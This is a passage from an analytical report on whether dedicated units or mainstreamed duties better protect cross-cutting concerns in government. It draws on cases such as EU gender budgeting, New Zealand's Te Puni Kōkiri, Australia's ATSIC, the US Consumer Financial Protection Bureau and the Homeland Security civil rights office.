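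The law on direct payments to farmers, the largest programme in the budget at more than €300 billion, contained no such requirement. The Commission did not know how much of the money went to women. In Sweden in 2019, women made up 16 percent of applicants but received 7 percent of the payments. The Spanish region of Andalusia used about 90 percent of its budget programmes to promote gender equality but had to leave out this one, because EU rules fixed how the payments worked. The comparison is imperfect, though, because officials have many ways to take women into account when running a training scheme but few when paying farmers by the hectare, whatever the reporting requirements.

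### What has changed since the audit

The Commission has strengthened some of its rules and now has an equality task force, led from its central secretariat, and coordinators in its departments. It also scores its spending on how far the money promotes gender equality. *Making the next EU budget work for gender equality and women's rights* (2026), by the EU's gender equality agency, EIGE, gives the results for 2021 to 2024. Two percent of the budget received the highest score and 10 percent the next. Another 5 percent had the potential to promote gender equality, and the remaining 83 percent had no significant bearing on it.

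Other changes come closer to hard incentives. Since 2022, universities, research organisations and public bodies have needed a gender equality plan to get money from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The law and action plan for the EU's work abroad set a target of making gender equality a main or significant aim of 85 percent of new actions. But only 28 of 53 programmes had any provisions on gender equality in their regulations. In February 2026 the European Commission (2026) told Parliament that inconsistent rules had limited what the budget could do for gender equality.

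Its proposal for the 2028 to 2034 budget of almost €2 trillion, published in July 2025, would replace those scattered rules with a single regulation on tracking spending and measuring performance. According to D'Alfonso, Mileusnic and Peters (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, the regulation's common principles cover climate and biodiversity, social policies, gender equality and avoiding significant harm to the environment. This could make the duty more binding, because it would apply to every programme in the same way.

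The proposal could also leave the duty with less to enforce. It would cut the number of programmes from 52 to 16, and EIGE warns that larger programmes may lose sight of gender equality objectives. It reserves no money for gender equality, which EIGE calls the least institutionalised of the common priorities. EGBN's *Putting Gender Equality and Women's Rights at the Core* (2025), a campaign network's brief, calls the proposal a step back from combining mainstreaming with targeted action. It finds that only the programme for work outside the EU still systematically includes gender objectives and duties.

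### When compulsion produces paperwork

The German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung fears that a simplified tracking system will replace real mainstreaming with "technical reporting". Many officials had the same worry long before. Catherine Weaver's 2008 study of the World Bank found that supporters of gender equality there had avoided formal mandates because they expected resentment and a "sterile filling-in of boxes in standard documents". Many European Commission officials also preferred training and persuasion, which they thought would produce more consistent results in time. The World Bank's later experience with its gender tag partly confirmed these worries.

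An organisation can use pressure and persuasion together. An official in the Commission's personnel department said it was trying to persuade staff even while it published the rankings. But the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston has pointed out that the two are in tension, because persuasion tends to work best in private and public criticism can make people defensive.

The staffing programme largely avoided empty compliance because its main targets counted what its supporters wanted, the appointment of women, and paperwork alone could not produce that. Departments could adopt an action plan and then ignore it, so the appointment figures are better evidence than the number of plans. Governments could look for similarly direct measures in policy, such as how much farm support reaches women, although a fairer share of the payments would not alone prove the policy was good.

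The proposed budget rules do not go far in this direction. The European Court of Auditors' *Opinion 10/2026* (2026) welcomes the common rules but finds that they include no indicators of long-term impact, and that about a quarter of the types of spending have no indicator of results. For environmental and social priorities, the Commission would fix in advance what share of each type of spending counts as a contribution. That would stop project teams from inflating their scores. But the calculation would use estimates instead of actual spending, and the auditors think some of the shares are wrong, so the budget could appear to do more for these priorities than it does.

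## What happened when governments switched from one arrangement to the other?

The European Commission's two gender duties differed in their incentives while the organisation stayed the same. Some governments have changed the organisation itself, moving a concern from a dedicated unit to ordinary departments or the reverse. New Zealand abolished its Department of Māori Affairs in 1989, and Australia abolished its Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Commission in 2004 and 2005. Both passed the programmes to ordinary departments. The United States did the opposite with consumer financial protection, giving a single bureau work that several regulators had shared.

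### New Zealand gives the work to ordinary departments

Labour ministers closed the Department of Māori Affairs partly because they wanted iwi, or tribes, to run many services for Māori, New Zealand's indigenous people. The government elected in 1990 dropped that plan and relied on departments that serve everybody, such as the Ministry of Health. In January 1992 a small ministry, Te Puni Kōkiri, replaced the two temporary bodies that had followed the old department. Its founding law required it to promote Māori achievement in fields such as education and health, and to monitor every agency responsible for services to Māori, "for the purpose of ensuring the adequacy of those services". Departments did the work and a dedicated unit monitored them, which makes this the nearest precedent for having one unit monitor duties mainstreamed across agencies.

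The first assessments were unfavourable. In *Mainstreaming*, Parata (1994) described the trail of accountability on Māori issues as vague and elusive, and could find no consistent way to measure how many Māori had seen their lives improve. She noted that the plan to rely on iwi and the plan to rely on departments both started from the view that ordinary departments had failed Māori.

Parliament's auditors observed in *Delivering effective outputs for Māori* (Office of the Auditor-General, 1998) that Māori still had poor results on a number of social and economic measures, that agencies varied in their ability to serve Māori well, and that Māori remained under-represented in the public service. These were brief observations, not the results of a full audit. The auditors had consulted departments, drawn up a list of good practice, and tested it on one organisation that made policy and one that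 delivered services, then invited other agencies to review themselves against it. They did not count how many agencies fell short or compare the agencies with the old department.

The 1998 document shows that New Zealand had a combined approach by then, since most large agencies had their own Māori unit or adviser. The auditors asked agencies to give these specialists enough influence to change procedures and enough staff for their workload. They also warned that planners who concentrate on the biggest risks might overlook Māori, who made up about 13 percent of the population. An agency can therefore meet most of its targets while serving Māori badly.

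### The monitor that stopped reviewing

At first Te Puni Kōkiri put substantial resources into reviewing other agencies. Each review was meant to give an independent account of an agency's services to Māori, with comments the agency could use and standards for judging itself later. The ministry ended the reviews in 2003, according to *Positioning Te Puni Kōkiri for Strategic Impact*, a 2019 paper in which the Minister for Māori Development told Cabinet how the ministry should change. The ministry instead gave "second opinion" advice, commenting on other departments' policy proposals before ministers decided on them.

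The effects in health became public through the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates claims that the Crown has broken the 1840 treaty between Britain and Māori chiefs. Te Puni Kōkiri completed four health sector reviews between 1993 and 2004. Lisa Davies, one of its deputy chief executives, told the Tribunal that its leaders then changed direction to get involved earlier, while policy was being made. She accepted that there had been no "huge deliberate focus" on monitoring health since. The Tribunal found in *Hauora* (2019) that Te Puni Kōkiri had failed to carry out its statutory duty.

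The change of direction made some sense, because a comment on a draft can stop a bad policy, whereas a review finds the fault after the money is spent. But commenting on drafts could not show whether existing services worked. New Zealand reorganised primary care, the part of the health system people use first, in the early 2000s, partly to reduce inequality. Te Puni Kōkiri never reviewed whether the new strategy or its funding formula improved Māori health. The Waitangi Tribunal called Te Puni Kōkiri's monitoring of health since 2000 "wholly inadequate", given that Māori health was well known to be poor.

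The section of the law that set out Te Puni Kōkiri's duty required it to monitor and liaise, but gave it no means of making an agency change. Davies pointed out that the law did not specify a method either. The ministry could therefore treat policy advice as monitoring and stop its reviews without any amendment to the law.

It was also short of staff. Its headcount stayed roughly constant from the start while its duties grew. By 2019 it was administering 16 funds, supporting other agencies' consultations with Māori, and acting as official observer in the settlement of treaty claims. Between July 2018 and February 2019 it gave second opinions on about half the papers that went to Cabinet committees. The minister told colleagues that this had stretched its resources and limited its influence on the rest of government.

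Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of competing tasks usually explains why ordinary departments neglect a shared concern. In New Zealand it seems to explain the monitor's behaviour too. A Cabinet paper comes with a deadline and a waiting minister, while few people notice if a review of hospital services is a year late or never appears. Extra staff could easily have ended up commenting on the other half of the Cabinet papers. The ministry would also have been an awkward reviewer, because it would sometimes have judged policies it had helped write.

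Other sources of information on Māori health shrank in the same period. From 2009 the government no longer required the boards that ran local health services to publish their results for Māori, although they still reported them to the Ministry of Health. In 2016 the ministry closed its Māori health unit, and nobody has since repeated the unit's reports on funding for Māori health providers. One senior health manager told the Tribunal that some primary care organisations had resisted publishing separate Māori health plans because they were uncomfortable showing the inequalities among their patients.

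There is some evidence that publishing results helps. The Auditor-General suggested that immunisation rates among Māori and Pacific peoples had improved because the government set specific targets for those groups and published the results. The same health manager thought sharing figures inside the system had also led to better results for Māori in his district. But the Tribunal found that performance across the country varied widely and was poor overall.

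### What agencies could show by 2026

In a 2019 paper, the minister asked Te Puni Kōkiri to start formal monitoring again. She decided against changing the law or the structure of government, so the ministry was to make room by doing less of its other work. Te Puni Kōkiri (2020) published a refreshed approach and a pilot review of the Ministry of Social Development's employment services in Auckland. The Public Service Act 2020 gave the whole public service new responsibilities towards Māori, and the main agencies had to write plans for building their staff's ability to work with Māori. A panel of experts reviewed the plans in early 2022.

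Auditors reported on the results in April 2026, in *Improving the public service's capability to engage with Māori*. This seems to be the audit that the Office of the Auditor-General's *Enhancing our impact in te ao Māori* had scheduled for 2025/26, on how agencies were carrying out their responsibilities under the Act and measuring the effects. Agencies had produced the plans, but most could not show that their efforts were making a difference, according to Radio Waatea's *Audit Finds Public Service Falling Short on Māori Outcomes*. They recorded what they did but had no data linking it to improvements for Māori.

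Parata had made much the same complaint 32 years earlier, and the problem had persisted through several governments and at least two attempts at monitoring. However, the audit tested whether agencies could demonstrate results, and they may have achieved results they didn't measure. The problem also extends beyond mainstreamed duties. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Report highlights lessons for public organisations supporting improved outcomes for Māori* (2023) covered four initiatives with money set aside for Māori. Its auditors found the same lack of reporting on whether these were achieving what the government expected, and called it an issue "common across the public sector". New Zealand's agencies may simply be bad at measuring results, whoever is responsible for achieving them.

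Whānau Ora, a dedicated programme, gives a more direct comparison. It has supported extended families (whānau) since 2010, and reviews have found that it succeeded for many of them. In 2019 the government asked other public organisations to adopt its approach and invest more in it. According to Scoop's *Auditor-General*, the Auditor-General found limited progress four years later and thought that Te Puni Kōkiri needed a clearer and stronger mandate to spread the approach. The original programme had its own money and purpose, which the wider public service lacked, but families who sign up for a programme may also be easier to help than families in general.

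Treaty settlements contain thousands of promises, such as offering an iwi the first chance to buy surplus public land, and many agencies share the job of keeping them. Te Puni Kōkiri took over responsibility for overseeing them in February 2025, adding to its monitoring work. Two months later, the Office of the Auditor-General concluded that there had been little effective accountability for the promises and that information about them was improving but still inadequate. It recommended that Te Puni Kōkiri regularly assess progress and report it to ministers (RNZ, 2025).

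Te Puni Kōkiri's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes an increased focus on monitoring. Its page *Monitoring and mentoring*, updated in July 2026, says the ministry will analyse data, report on government targets and advise agencies on using evidence. This is closer to what Parliament asked for in 1991. But the page mentions no power to compel anyone, and staff who mentor an agency may find it harder to criticise it publicly.

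### Australia closes an elected commission

The Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Commission (ATSIC), which began work in 1990, both represented Indigenous Australians and ran federal programmes, two roles that governments usually keep apart. Indigenous Australians elected its regional councils, and its largest programmes paid for community jobs and housing. It never controlled most of the services its voters used, because state governments ran the schools and hospitals, and the federal health department took over Indigenous health programmes in 1995. Critics nevertheless often blamed ATSIC for the state of Indigenous health and education.

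By 2003 the commission's leaders were caught up in scandal, and the government had moved its spending to a separate agency, citing conflicts of interest. An official review that year recommended reforming the commission and giving its regions more power. In 2004 both main parties decided to abolish it. Its programmes, worth about a billion Australian dollars a year, moved to ordinary departments that July, and Parliament abolished the national board and regional councils in 2005.

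Ministers knew that scattering the programmes could leave each department working alone. Their whole-of-government plan therefore included a central coordinating office and regional centres where staff from several departments would work together. Officials would also sign agreements with communities on what each side would do. The plan drew on trials that had begun in 2002 at eight sites, each led by a federal department.

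The trial was meant to simplify funding, but in 2006 an evaluator found that the number of separate funding agreements at Wadeye, a remote town in the Northern Territory and one of the eight sites, had risen from about 60 to more than 90. National auditors who examined the wider arrangements in 2007 found that departments were cooperating more. The auditors still wanted better information on what the departments achieved together and simpler funding for communities. Simon might have predicted these problems, because officials now shared an office but each department still decided on its own programmes and accounted for its own money.

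The evaluations of the trials could not settle whether the approach worked. Different consultants studied different sites and relied heavily on interviews with officials and community leaders. Critics pointed out that most sites lacked good data from before the trials, and that nobody had chosen similar communities for comparison. The consultants could report whether people thought departments were working together better, but not whether more children were attending school as a result. The government had already adopted the approach nationwide in 2004, two years before the evaluations appeared.

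A 2010 federal spending review judged the results of decades of Indigenous programmes very disappointing. Because it covered years both before and after ATSIC's abolition, it is weak evidence of which arrangement was better. After the 2013 election a new government gathered most of the programmes into the prime minister's department, and since 2019 they have had their own national agency, which, unlike ATSIC, has no elected members.

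### The United States collects consumer protection in one bureau

Before 2010, federal responsibility for protecting borrowers was spread over seven agencies. The Federal Reserve wrote most of the rules. It and four other regulators checked whether the banks, thrifts and credit unions they supervised followed those rules. The housing department handled some mortgage paperwork. Lenders that were not banks made many of the risky home loans that later failed, and the Federal Trade Commission could sue these lenders but had no power to send in examiners.

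The Treasury set out the official diagnosis in its June 2009 plan for reform, and the Senate's banking committee largely repeated it in 2010. Bank regulators' core task was to keep banks solvent, and consumer protection came second. The two goals could conflict, since a loan with high fees or a misleading interest rate may be profitable for the bank, at least for a while. No agency was responsible for the whole market, so none had to answer for its failure. Some lenders could also choose their regulator by changing their type of licence, and regulators funded by fees from the firms they supervised had reason not to drive them away.

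The Federal Reserve's record supports this account. In 1994 Congress gave it the power to ban unfair and deceptive practices in mortgage lending by all kinds of lenders. It did not use the power broadly until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. This looks like a particularly clear example of Biber's argument about secondary goals, because the Fed already had the legal authority. But the Fed's leaders at the time also believed that markets would discipline lenders, and officials with the same belief might have been just as cautious in a dedicated bureau.

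The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 moved most of these powers to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which opened in July 2011. The bureau writes the rules, takes complaints from the public and can sue. It also examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets and many lenders that are not banks. Smaller banks stayed with their old regulators. Congress let the bureau draw its budget from the Federal Reserve so that lawmakers could not cut its funding in their yearly spending bills.

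By its own count, the bureau had obtained about $20 billion for consumers by early 2025 in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief. That far exceeds the cost of running it, but the figure doesn't measure how much the old regulators would have recovered or how many abuses the bureau prevented. Most research on outcomes concerns particular rules or the cost of supervision. Andreas Fuster, Matthew Plosser and James Vickery compared banks just above and below the $10 billion line and found little effect on the total volume of mortgage lending. This counts against the industry's warning that the bureau would sharply reduce lending, but it doesn't measure whether borrowers were treated more fairly.

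One of the best-documented gains for consumers came under the old arrangement. A 2009 law limited the fees that credit card companies could charge, and the Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, most of which took effect before the bureau opened. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the limits saved cardholders almost $12 billion a year. Evidently, a regulator with other priorities could protect consumers when Congress gave it exact instructions and deadlines. Similarly, in the European spending programmes, officials did more for gender equality when the law was specific.

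### One bureau, one target

In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismantle most of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) by cutting up to 90 percent of its staff, but a federal district court blocked the mass dismissals that March. A year later the Justice Department submitted a smaller plan. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) put the planned cut at about two-thirds of the workforce, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* put it at around half of the remaining staff. On June 19, 2026, an appeals court refused to let the administration carry out the plan immediately and left it to the district court to review it first.

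The bureau's protected budget had a weak point, because its director has to ask the Federal Reserve for the money. The acting director stopped asking, and the administration later argued that the bureau had no money it could legally draw while the Fed was running at a loss. The policy almost shut the bureau in 2025, though the administration has since suspended the policy (Law360, *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*). State attorneys general sued in December 2025, and a judge in Oregon ruled in September 2026 that the head of the bureau cannot refuse to replenish its funds (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*, 2026). Two other judges had reached similar decisions (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026).

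Concentrating the work made it easier to attack. After 2011, an administration that wanted to end federal consumer protection in finance needed control of only the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where before it would have needed the cooperation of several agencies, some of them designed to be independent of the president. But having a separate bureau also made the attack visible and gave its opponents a specific institution to defend in court. By contrast, a management decision ended New Zealand's agency reviews in 2003, and the Waitangi Tribunal did not rule on the lapse until 2019.

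Courts can keep a bureau open and funded more easily than they can make it do its job well. The bureau dropped many of its pending lawsuits against financial companies in 2025, and judges have little power to make it bring new ones. An administration with the same aims would probably have cut consumer work at the older regulators too, so it is hard to say how much consumers lost from concentrating the work in one agency.

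### What else changed at the same time

All three reorganisations followed a scandal or a crisis, which distorts any comparison of before and after. New Zealand's department had been damaged in 1986 by a scandal over an unauthorised attempt to borrow hundreds of millions of dollars abroad. Australia closed its commission when the commission's reputation was at its lowest. Congress judged the divided American regulators after the worst housing crash since the 1930s. A replacement created at such a moment is likely to look better for a while, even if it is no better designed.

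Outcomes also depend on much larger forces. In the early 1990s, just after New Zealand's change, about a quarter of the Māori workforce was unemployed. The whole economy was in recession, and the government had been restructuring forestry, the railways and other state industries that employed many Māori. A comparison that ignored such forces would attribute both the unemployment and the later recovery to mainstreaming.

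In each case, several things also changed at once. Within about a year, Australia transferred its programmes, abolished Indigenous people's elected representation and moved the commission's evaluation office to the finance department. An increase in neglect could have come from any of these changes. The American bureau gained powers over non-bank lenders that no federal regulator had held before, so its activity may be due as much to those powers as to its being a single organisation. Simon would have stressed the powers, and the credit card rules give him some support, since the old regulators also did better once Congress had settled what they should do.

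These problems affect evidence about what the agencies did less than evidence about how people's lives changed. For example, a recession can raise unemployment, but it cannot explain why Te Puni Kōkiri stopped reviewing health services while its legal duty to monitor them stayed the same.

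## Do dedicated units do better, and how do they fail?

Reorganisations seldom show whether a dedicated unit does better, because so much else changes at the same time. Researchers can instead examine many policy decisions and ask what difference a unit made to each. The Research Network on Gender Politics and the State (RNGS), which began work in 1995, did this for women's policy agencies. It defined these as any state body with a formal duty to advance women's status or gender equality, from ministries to advisory commissions.

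### Women's agencies in 130 debates

The network compared policy debates instead of countries, because a government may listen to women's groups on one subject and ignore them on another. In each country, researchers looked for three debates on each of four subjects (job training, abortion, prostitution and political representation) and added one on a "hot issue", a matter of national importance that was not mainly about women. RNGS's *Applications to Non-Western Countries*, a page describing the project's research, reports a final data set of 130 debates in 13 Western democracies over 30 years. A full set would have contained 169, but the researchers could not find them all. To check the coding, different people coded 22 of the debates, and they agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

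Mazur (2005), in *The Impact of Women's Participation and Leadership on Policy Outcomes*, explains how the network judged a women's agency. Suppose campaigners want a job-training scheme to reserve places for mothers returning to work. Researchers asked whether the government let the campaigners take part in the decision and whether it adopted their policy. They recorded a full success for the movement if it did both, and co-optation if it consulted the campaigners but changed nothing. They then classified what the women's agency had done in the same debate.

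| Agency's role | Did it back the movement's aims? | Did it change how people discussed the issue? |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | Yes | Yes, by bringing in the movement's view of gender |
| Marginal | Yes | No |
| Non-feminist | No | Yes, in some other way |
| Symbolic | No | No |

Dorothy McBride and Amy Mazur, two of the network's coordinators, published the main results in *The Politics of State Feminism* in 2010. According to RNGS, most agencies backed the movement's aims, and many of those also changed the terms of the debate. Agencies were Symbolic in a minority of debates, and they rarely worked against what campaigners wanted.

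However, campaigners could usually succeed without an agency. McBride and Mazur describe the agencies as a back-up that made the difference when other conditions were bad, for instance when the governing majority was unsympathetic or the decision was closed to outsiders. Suppose campaigners take part in ten debates and win seven without help because the government is friendly. They would lose the other three on their own, but the agency helps them win one. The agency has changed the result in a third of the debates where they needed help, but a comparison of averages would make it look almost useless because total wins rise only from seven to eight.

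The network found no blueprint for a successful agency. Agencies with more administrative resources were not reliably more effective, and neither were those that worked with stronger movements or left-wing governments. This casts some doubt on the view, common since the Beijing conference, that women's offices failed because they lacked money and rank. But a modest effect of money might not be detectable in 130 debates spread over so many countries, subjects and decades.

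The study is also less informative about cross-cutting concerns than its size suggests. Anyone would expect a women's agency to have a say on four of its five subjects. Only the hot issues tested whether an agency could affect a policy that most officials saw as unrelated to women, which is the problem mainstreaming was meant to solve. The researchers judged success by the policies governments adopted, so the results cannot show whether women's lives improved. They also did not compare agencies with mainstreaming.

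McBride and Mazur (2012) later reviewed research on other regions in *Gender Machineries Worldwide*, written for the World Bank. They suggest that in some countries several agencies that each cover one subject, such as labour or health, can be more effective than a large ministry responsible for everything. A large equality ministry may have the same difficulty as an ordinary department with too many cross-cutting duties.

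Conditions were often worse outside the West. Five years after Beijing, a United Nations review still found national women's offices short of money and staff and in "relatively powerless locations" within government, according to the foreword to Rai (2003), *Mainstreaming gender, democratizing the state?*. Some offices ran their own programmes, such as shelters for victims of domestic violence. Goetz, a political scientist who compared such offices for the UN, thought these programmes could meet neglected needs and serve as examples to other departments, but were usually too small and isolated to change policy across government. The World Bank had a similar difficulty with projects devoted to gender equality. Its evaluators found that half of them were pilots that others might copy, but only 22 percent had a strategy for scaling up.

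### An office for a value the agency does not put first

Some dedicated units sit inside the agency whose behaviour they try to change. In *Offices of Goodness* (2014), the American law professor Margo Schlanger calls them "offices of goodness", where "goodness" means any value that limits or conflicts with an agency's main mission, such as civil rights in a police force. She contrasts them with two alternatives. Congress can try to mainstream the value, using supervision and incentives to spread it through the agency's ranks, or it can give another agency more say in the first one's affairs.

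Her main example is the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties in the US Department of Homeland Security, which she led in 2010 and 2011. Congress created the department in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, by combining 22 agencies, including those that guard the borders and enforce immigration law. Congress included a civil rights officer because it saw that such a large security department could threaten people's liberties. By 2014 the office had 104 staff and a budget of just over $20 million a year. It investigated complaints from the public, advised on policy and managed the department's equal employment rules, but it could not give orders to the border agencies.

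An office like this has to gain influence by other means. Its staff can join working groups, comment on draft policies, train colleagues, investigate complaints and report to Congress. Adrian Vermeule, another law professor, argued in a review for Jotwell, a legal journal, that this might work because officials have limited time and attention, and often neglect a value because nobody in the room thinks of it. Someone whose job is to raise it can therefore change a decision without having any power over it. Colleagues may also accommodate the office because they know it can alert Congress or the press. Vermeule thought such offices could reduce neglect even if they were "helpless in the face of willful and deliberate abuse".

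Outside pressure gave the office some of its influence. In 2009 it objected on civil liberties grounds to a departmental intelligence bulletin about right-wing extremism, but the department issued the bulletin anyway. Congressional Republicans were furious when they found out, and the department told the office to review future intelligence reports. The office then checked thousands of reports and objected when analysts treated political or religious beliefs as signs of violence. It had made a similar argument before, but its colleagues did not have to listen until politicians took an interest. Schlanger concludes more generally that both the influence and the commitment of these offices depend on reinforcement from Congress, courts, campaigners or other agencies.

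The office's effect on other decisions is harder to establish. In 2011 the department suspended a scheme that had required immigrants from 25 mostly Muslim countries to register and undergo extra checks. The office said the views it had passed on from community groups "significantly contributed" to the suspension. But senior officials had been considering ending the scheme since 2006, and new data systems had made it redundant.

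### Ignored by colleagues, or too close to them

Schlanger thinks these offices face two dangers. Colleagues may shut them out of meetings or ignore their advice, or the staff may gradually adopt their colleagues' views.

Both seem to have happened at Homeland Security. Sinnar's *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (2015) draws on interviews with more than forty people to study three bodies that protect rights within the American security agencies, including Schlanger's old office. Former staff said the border and immigration agencies ignored the office's recommendations and stalled when it sent them complaints. One said the office had "zero influence" over most of the policy areas it worked on. Some blamed Schlanger for seldom asking the head of the department to settle disputes, which meant the office lost whenever a stronger agency refused its advice. Schlanger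 has written that such appeals use up a lot of political capital. The department's leaders had trouble controlling its largest agencies, so an appeal might not have helped much. The case closely matches that of Simon's training officer, whose advice the police chief could ignore.

The office also lacked expertise in national security. None of its first three heads had worked in the field, and former staff said this was why law enforcement officers did not respect the office. Its inexperience may also have made it reluctant to question claims about security. Civil liberties groups wanted border agents to search a traveller's laptop or phone only if they had some reason to suspect that person. The office assessed the issue at the department's request and concluded that such a rule could harm operations without improving civil rights. Sinnar found that the office devoted a single sentence to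 "success stories" from searches based on hunches, and apparently did not check them. The full assessment became public only eighteen months later, after a freedom of information request.

This could mean that the office was captured by its colleagues, or that it weighed the arguments and concluded the searches were justified. It did persuade the border agency to record its reasons for each search, and Schlanger has defended its recommendations. Sinnar had earlier co-written a report criticising the searches. But without examining the evidence for the success stories, the office could not have known whether the searches were worth the burden on travellers.

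Measures meant to stop a dedicated unit from being ignored can make it more likely to be captured. Schlanger's *Infiltrate the NSA* proposed guaranteed access for the new civil liberties office at the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency would have to notify the office of any change that might affect privacy, and report each year on what every surveillance programme affecting Americans had contributed to the agency's work. But staff who attend more meetings come under more pressure to approve what their colleagues want. To counter this, Schlanger recommended hiring people from campaign groups, sending staff to outside conferences and creating enough jobs elsewhere in which a commitment to civil liberties would be valued. Secrecy made all three difficult. Security clearance could take months, and the office's director had brought in five people from within the NSA and only one outside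 privacy expert.

Some offices may keep their commitment better than others. Bereni and Revillard (2018) argue in *Movement Institutions* that protest was part of the routine work of French women's agencies, not just something a few activists inside them did. If they are right, an office's habits can partly protect its purpose even when committed individuals leave.

In Sinnar's account, the US Justice Department's inspector general achieved more. The inspector general is an internal investigator who does not answer to the department in the way a civil rights office does. In the decade after the 2001 attacks, the inspector general published rigorous reviews of counterterrorism practices, and the department ended some of the practices they exposed. Yet the office's general job was to promote efficiency, and a 2001 law added civil rights complaints. The comparison is between two different departments,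 but it suggests that independence and the ability to investigate may matter more than a dedicated mission. The office's rights reviews later fell behind, which it blamed on the department's reluctance to hand over information.

### When colleagues leave it to the unit

A unit with respected and committed staff can still lead everyone else to do less. Evaluators at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), a public lender that works mainly in central and eastern Europe and nearby regions, saw this risk in their own bank. It had a strong gender strategy and a small expert team, but it often fell short in carrying the strategy out. EBRD's *Evaluation insights on International Financial Institutions' support to gender mainstreaming* (2025) warns against relying too heavily on such a team and recommends giving more responsibility to "gender champions" elsewhere in the bank,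 partly to relieve the experts. The evaluators also thought clients needed more expert help during projects, since many did not understand why gender mattered to their projects.

Two decades earlier, Swedish embassy staff had likewise treated gender as the focal points' job. An official with deadlines to meet can reasonably assume that her own effort matters less if a colleague is paid to look after the concern, so the staff need not have been hostile to the concern itself.

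Suppose a bank has 1,000 project staff who each spend 20 hours a year on gender, or 20,000 hours in total. It then sets up a unit of ten specialists who each work 1,600 hours a year, adding 16,000. If the other staff cut their effort to 10 hours each, the bank still gains 6,000 hours. If they stop altogether, it loses 4,000. The specialists' hours are probably worth more because they know the subject, but they cannot attend every project meeting. No evaluation seems to have measured how much colleagues reduce their effort after a unit is created, so it is unclear which outcome is more common.

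### How one decision can end a unit

The Office of Technology Assessment advised the US Congress on the likely effects of new technologies, from medical scanners to missile defence. Congress created it in 1972, and a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. It produced about 750 reports. By the mid-1990s it had roughly 140 staff and cost roughly $22 million a year, about one percent of what Congress spent on itself and its supporting agencies.

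Republicans won both houses in November 1994 after promising to cut the cost of government, and they wanted to begin with Congress. Some also thought the office was slow, duplicated the work of other advisers or leaned towards the Democrats. Congress stopped funding the office, which closed in September 1995, but never repealed the law that had created it. Its careful balance between the parties had helped it appear neutral, but its main beneficiaries were the politicians who decided to close it, and few voters knew it existed.

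Congress went about seven years without a replacement, and the original staff had dispersed by the time its audit office began doing technology assessments on a trial basis in 2002. The audit office set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. Rebuilding an office's expertise takes much longer than closing the office, which can happen in months.

The Homeland Security office had stronger legal protection. In 2007 Congress required the department to give the office the people and information it needed and to consult it on new policies. Congress also often gave the office more money than the department requested. But in 2025 the Trump administration sent dismissal notices to about 300 people, the entire staff of the office and of two smaller offices that helped the public with immigration problems. A spokeswoman said the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement and often acted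 as "internal adversaries that slow down operations". Schlanger, in *What's Behind DHS's Abuses*, replied that Congress had wanted the office to slow down operations that threatened civil rights. The administration argued that the law required only a civil rights "officer", not an office.

The dismissals could mean that the office was effective, since an administration has little reason to remove something that makes no difference, or that it was weak and had few powerful supporters. According to Schlanger, the office had helped to improve policies on sexual abuse in detention and on language barriers. Its staff also raised the alarm when the first Trump administration separated families at the border without recording where the children's relatives were. She accepts, however, that such offices cannot stop senior leaders who are determined to break the law.

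The department appeared to be moving towards an arrangement proposed in Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next Republican administration. Under that plan, a complaint about border agents would go to the border agency itself, and the civil rights officer would only tell people where to complain. This would be mainstreaming in form, but the agencies would be investigating themselves. A government can therefore use mainstreaming to get rid of a concern, as the Council of Europe's specialists had feared.

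How exposed a unit is depends on what it takes to close it. A court temporarily protected the American consumer finance bureau, which had its own law and budget, while a management decision was enough to end Te Puni Kōkiri's reviews. International bodies are harder for one leader to close. In September 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed assessing a merger of UN Women with the UN Population Fund, which works on reproductive health, as part of a wider effort to cut costs and overlap. Carrying out the merger needed the agreement of member states. UN Women was itself formed by merging four smaller bodies in 2010, so mergers do not always weaken a concern. But the Population Fund delivers contraceptives and maternity care, which are urgent and easy to count, and in a combined body this work could take priority over UN Women's job of pressing the rest of the UN to take gender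 into account.

### A central unit with people in the departments

Studies of the European Union cited by Mazur found that governments can easily avoid the intended effects of gender mainstreaming if they have no active, knowledgeable women's agency. Such an agency trains officials and notices when they comply only superficially.

Governments and banks that take a combined approach have to decide where to put their specialists. The Asian Development Bank recently moved its gender experts into a single Gender Equality Division. A specialist in a transport department hears about road projects early from her colleagues. In a central division, she can learn from other gender experts, apply the same standards as they do and go where she is most needed, but the road engineers have to remember to invite her. The evaluators expected the move to improve coordination, but warned that the bank could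 lose institutional memory, weaken the specialists' links with the departments that run projects, and come to depend on a small team, as the EBRD had done. The move is too recent to show whether the benefits will outweigh the problems.

The World Bank Group uses two versions of the combined approach. At the IFC, its private-sector arm, a central gender group works through leads for each region and product. These leads, many of whom manage other staff, coordinate with focal points in the industry departments. At the World Bank itself, no unit is responsible for coordinating gender expertise or ensuring that focal points have enough time and skill. The evaluators found that the focal points' problems were less pronounced at the IFC, which had also linked its global programmes, such as one on childcare, with its country work. This may have contributed to the higher gender scores of the IFC's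 advisory projects. But the World Bank does a broader range of work, and the evaluators doubted that it could easily copy the IFC.

Evaluations at several banks found that strengthening focal points and specialists led to better mainstreaming across sectors and regions. Focal points need a defined role and protected time in their work programmes, because without that time the extra work is the first thing they drop when they are busy. They also need to know the sector, since an expert on gender and transport may be of little use to an irrigation project. Managers should choose focal points by clear criteria and take the work into account in appraisals, which the World Bank often failed to do. Gender was not a recognised career path there, so ambitious staff had a reason to avoid it.

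A focal point also needs enough standing for colleagues to listen to her. The UN Development Programme often appointed junior staff, who seldom have the rank to challenge a project manager. A central unit can help by training focal points, answering their questions and supporting them in disputes, if it has some influence of its own.

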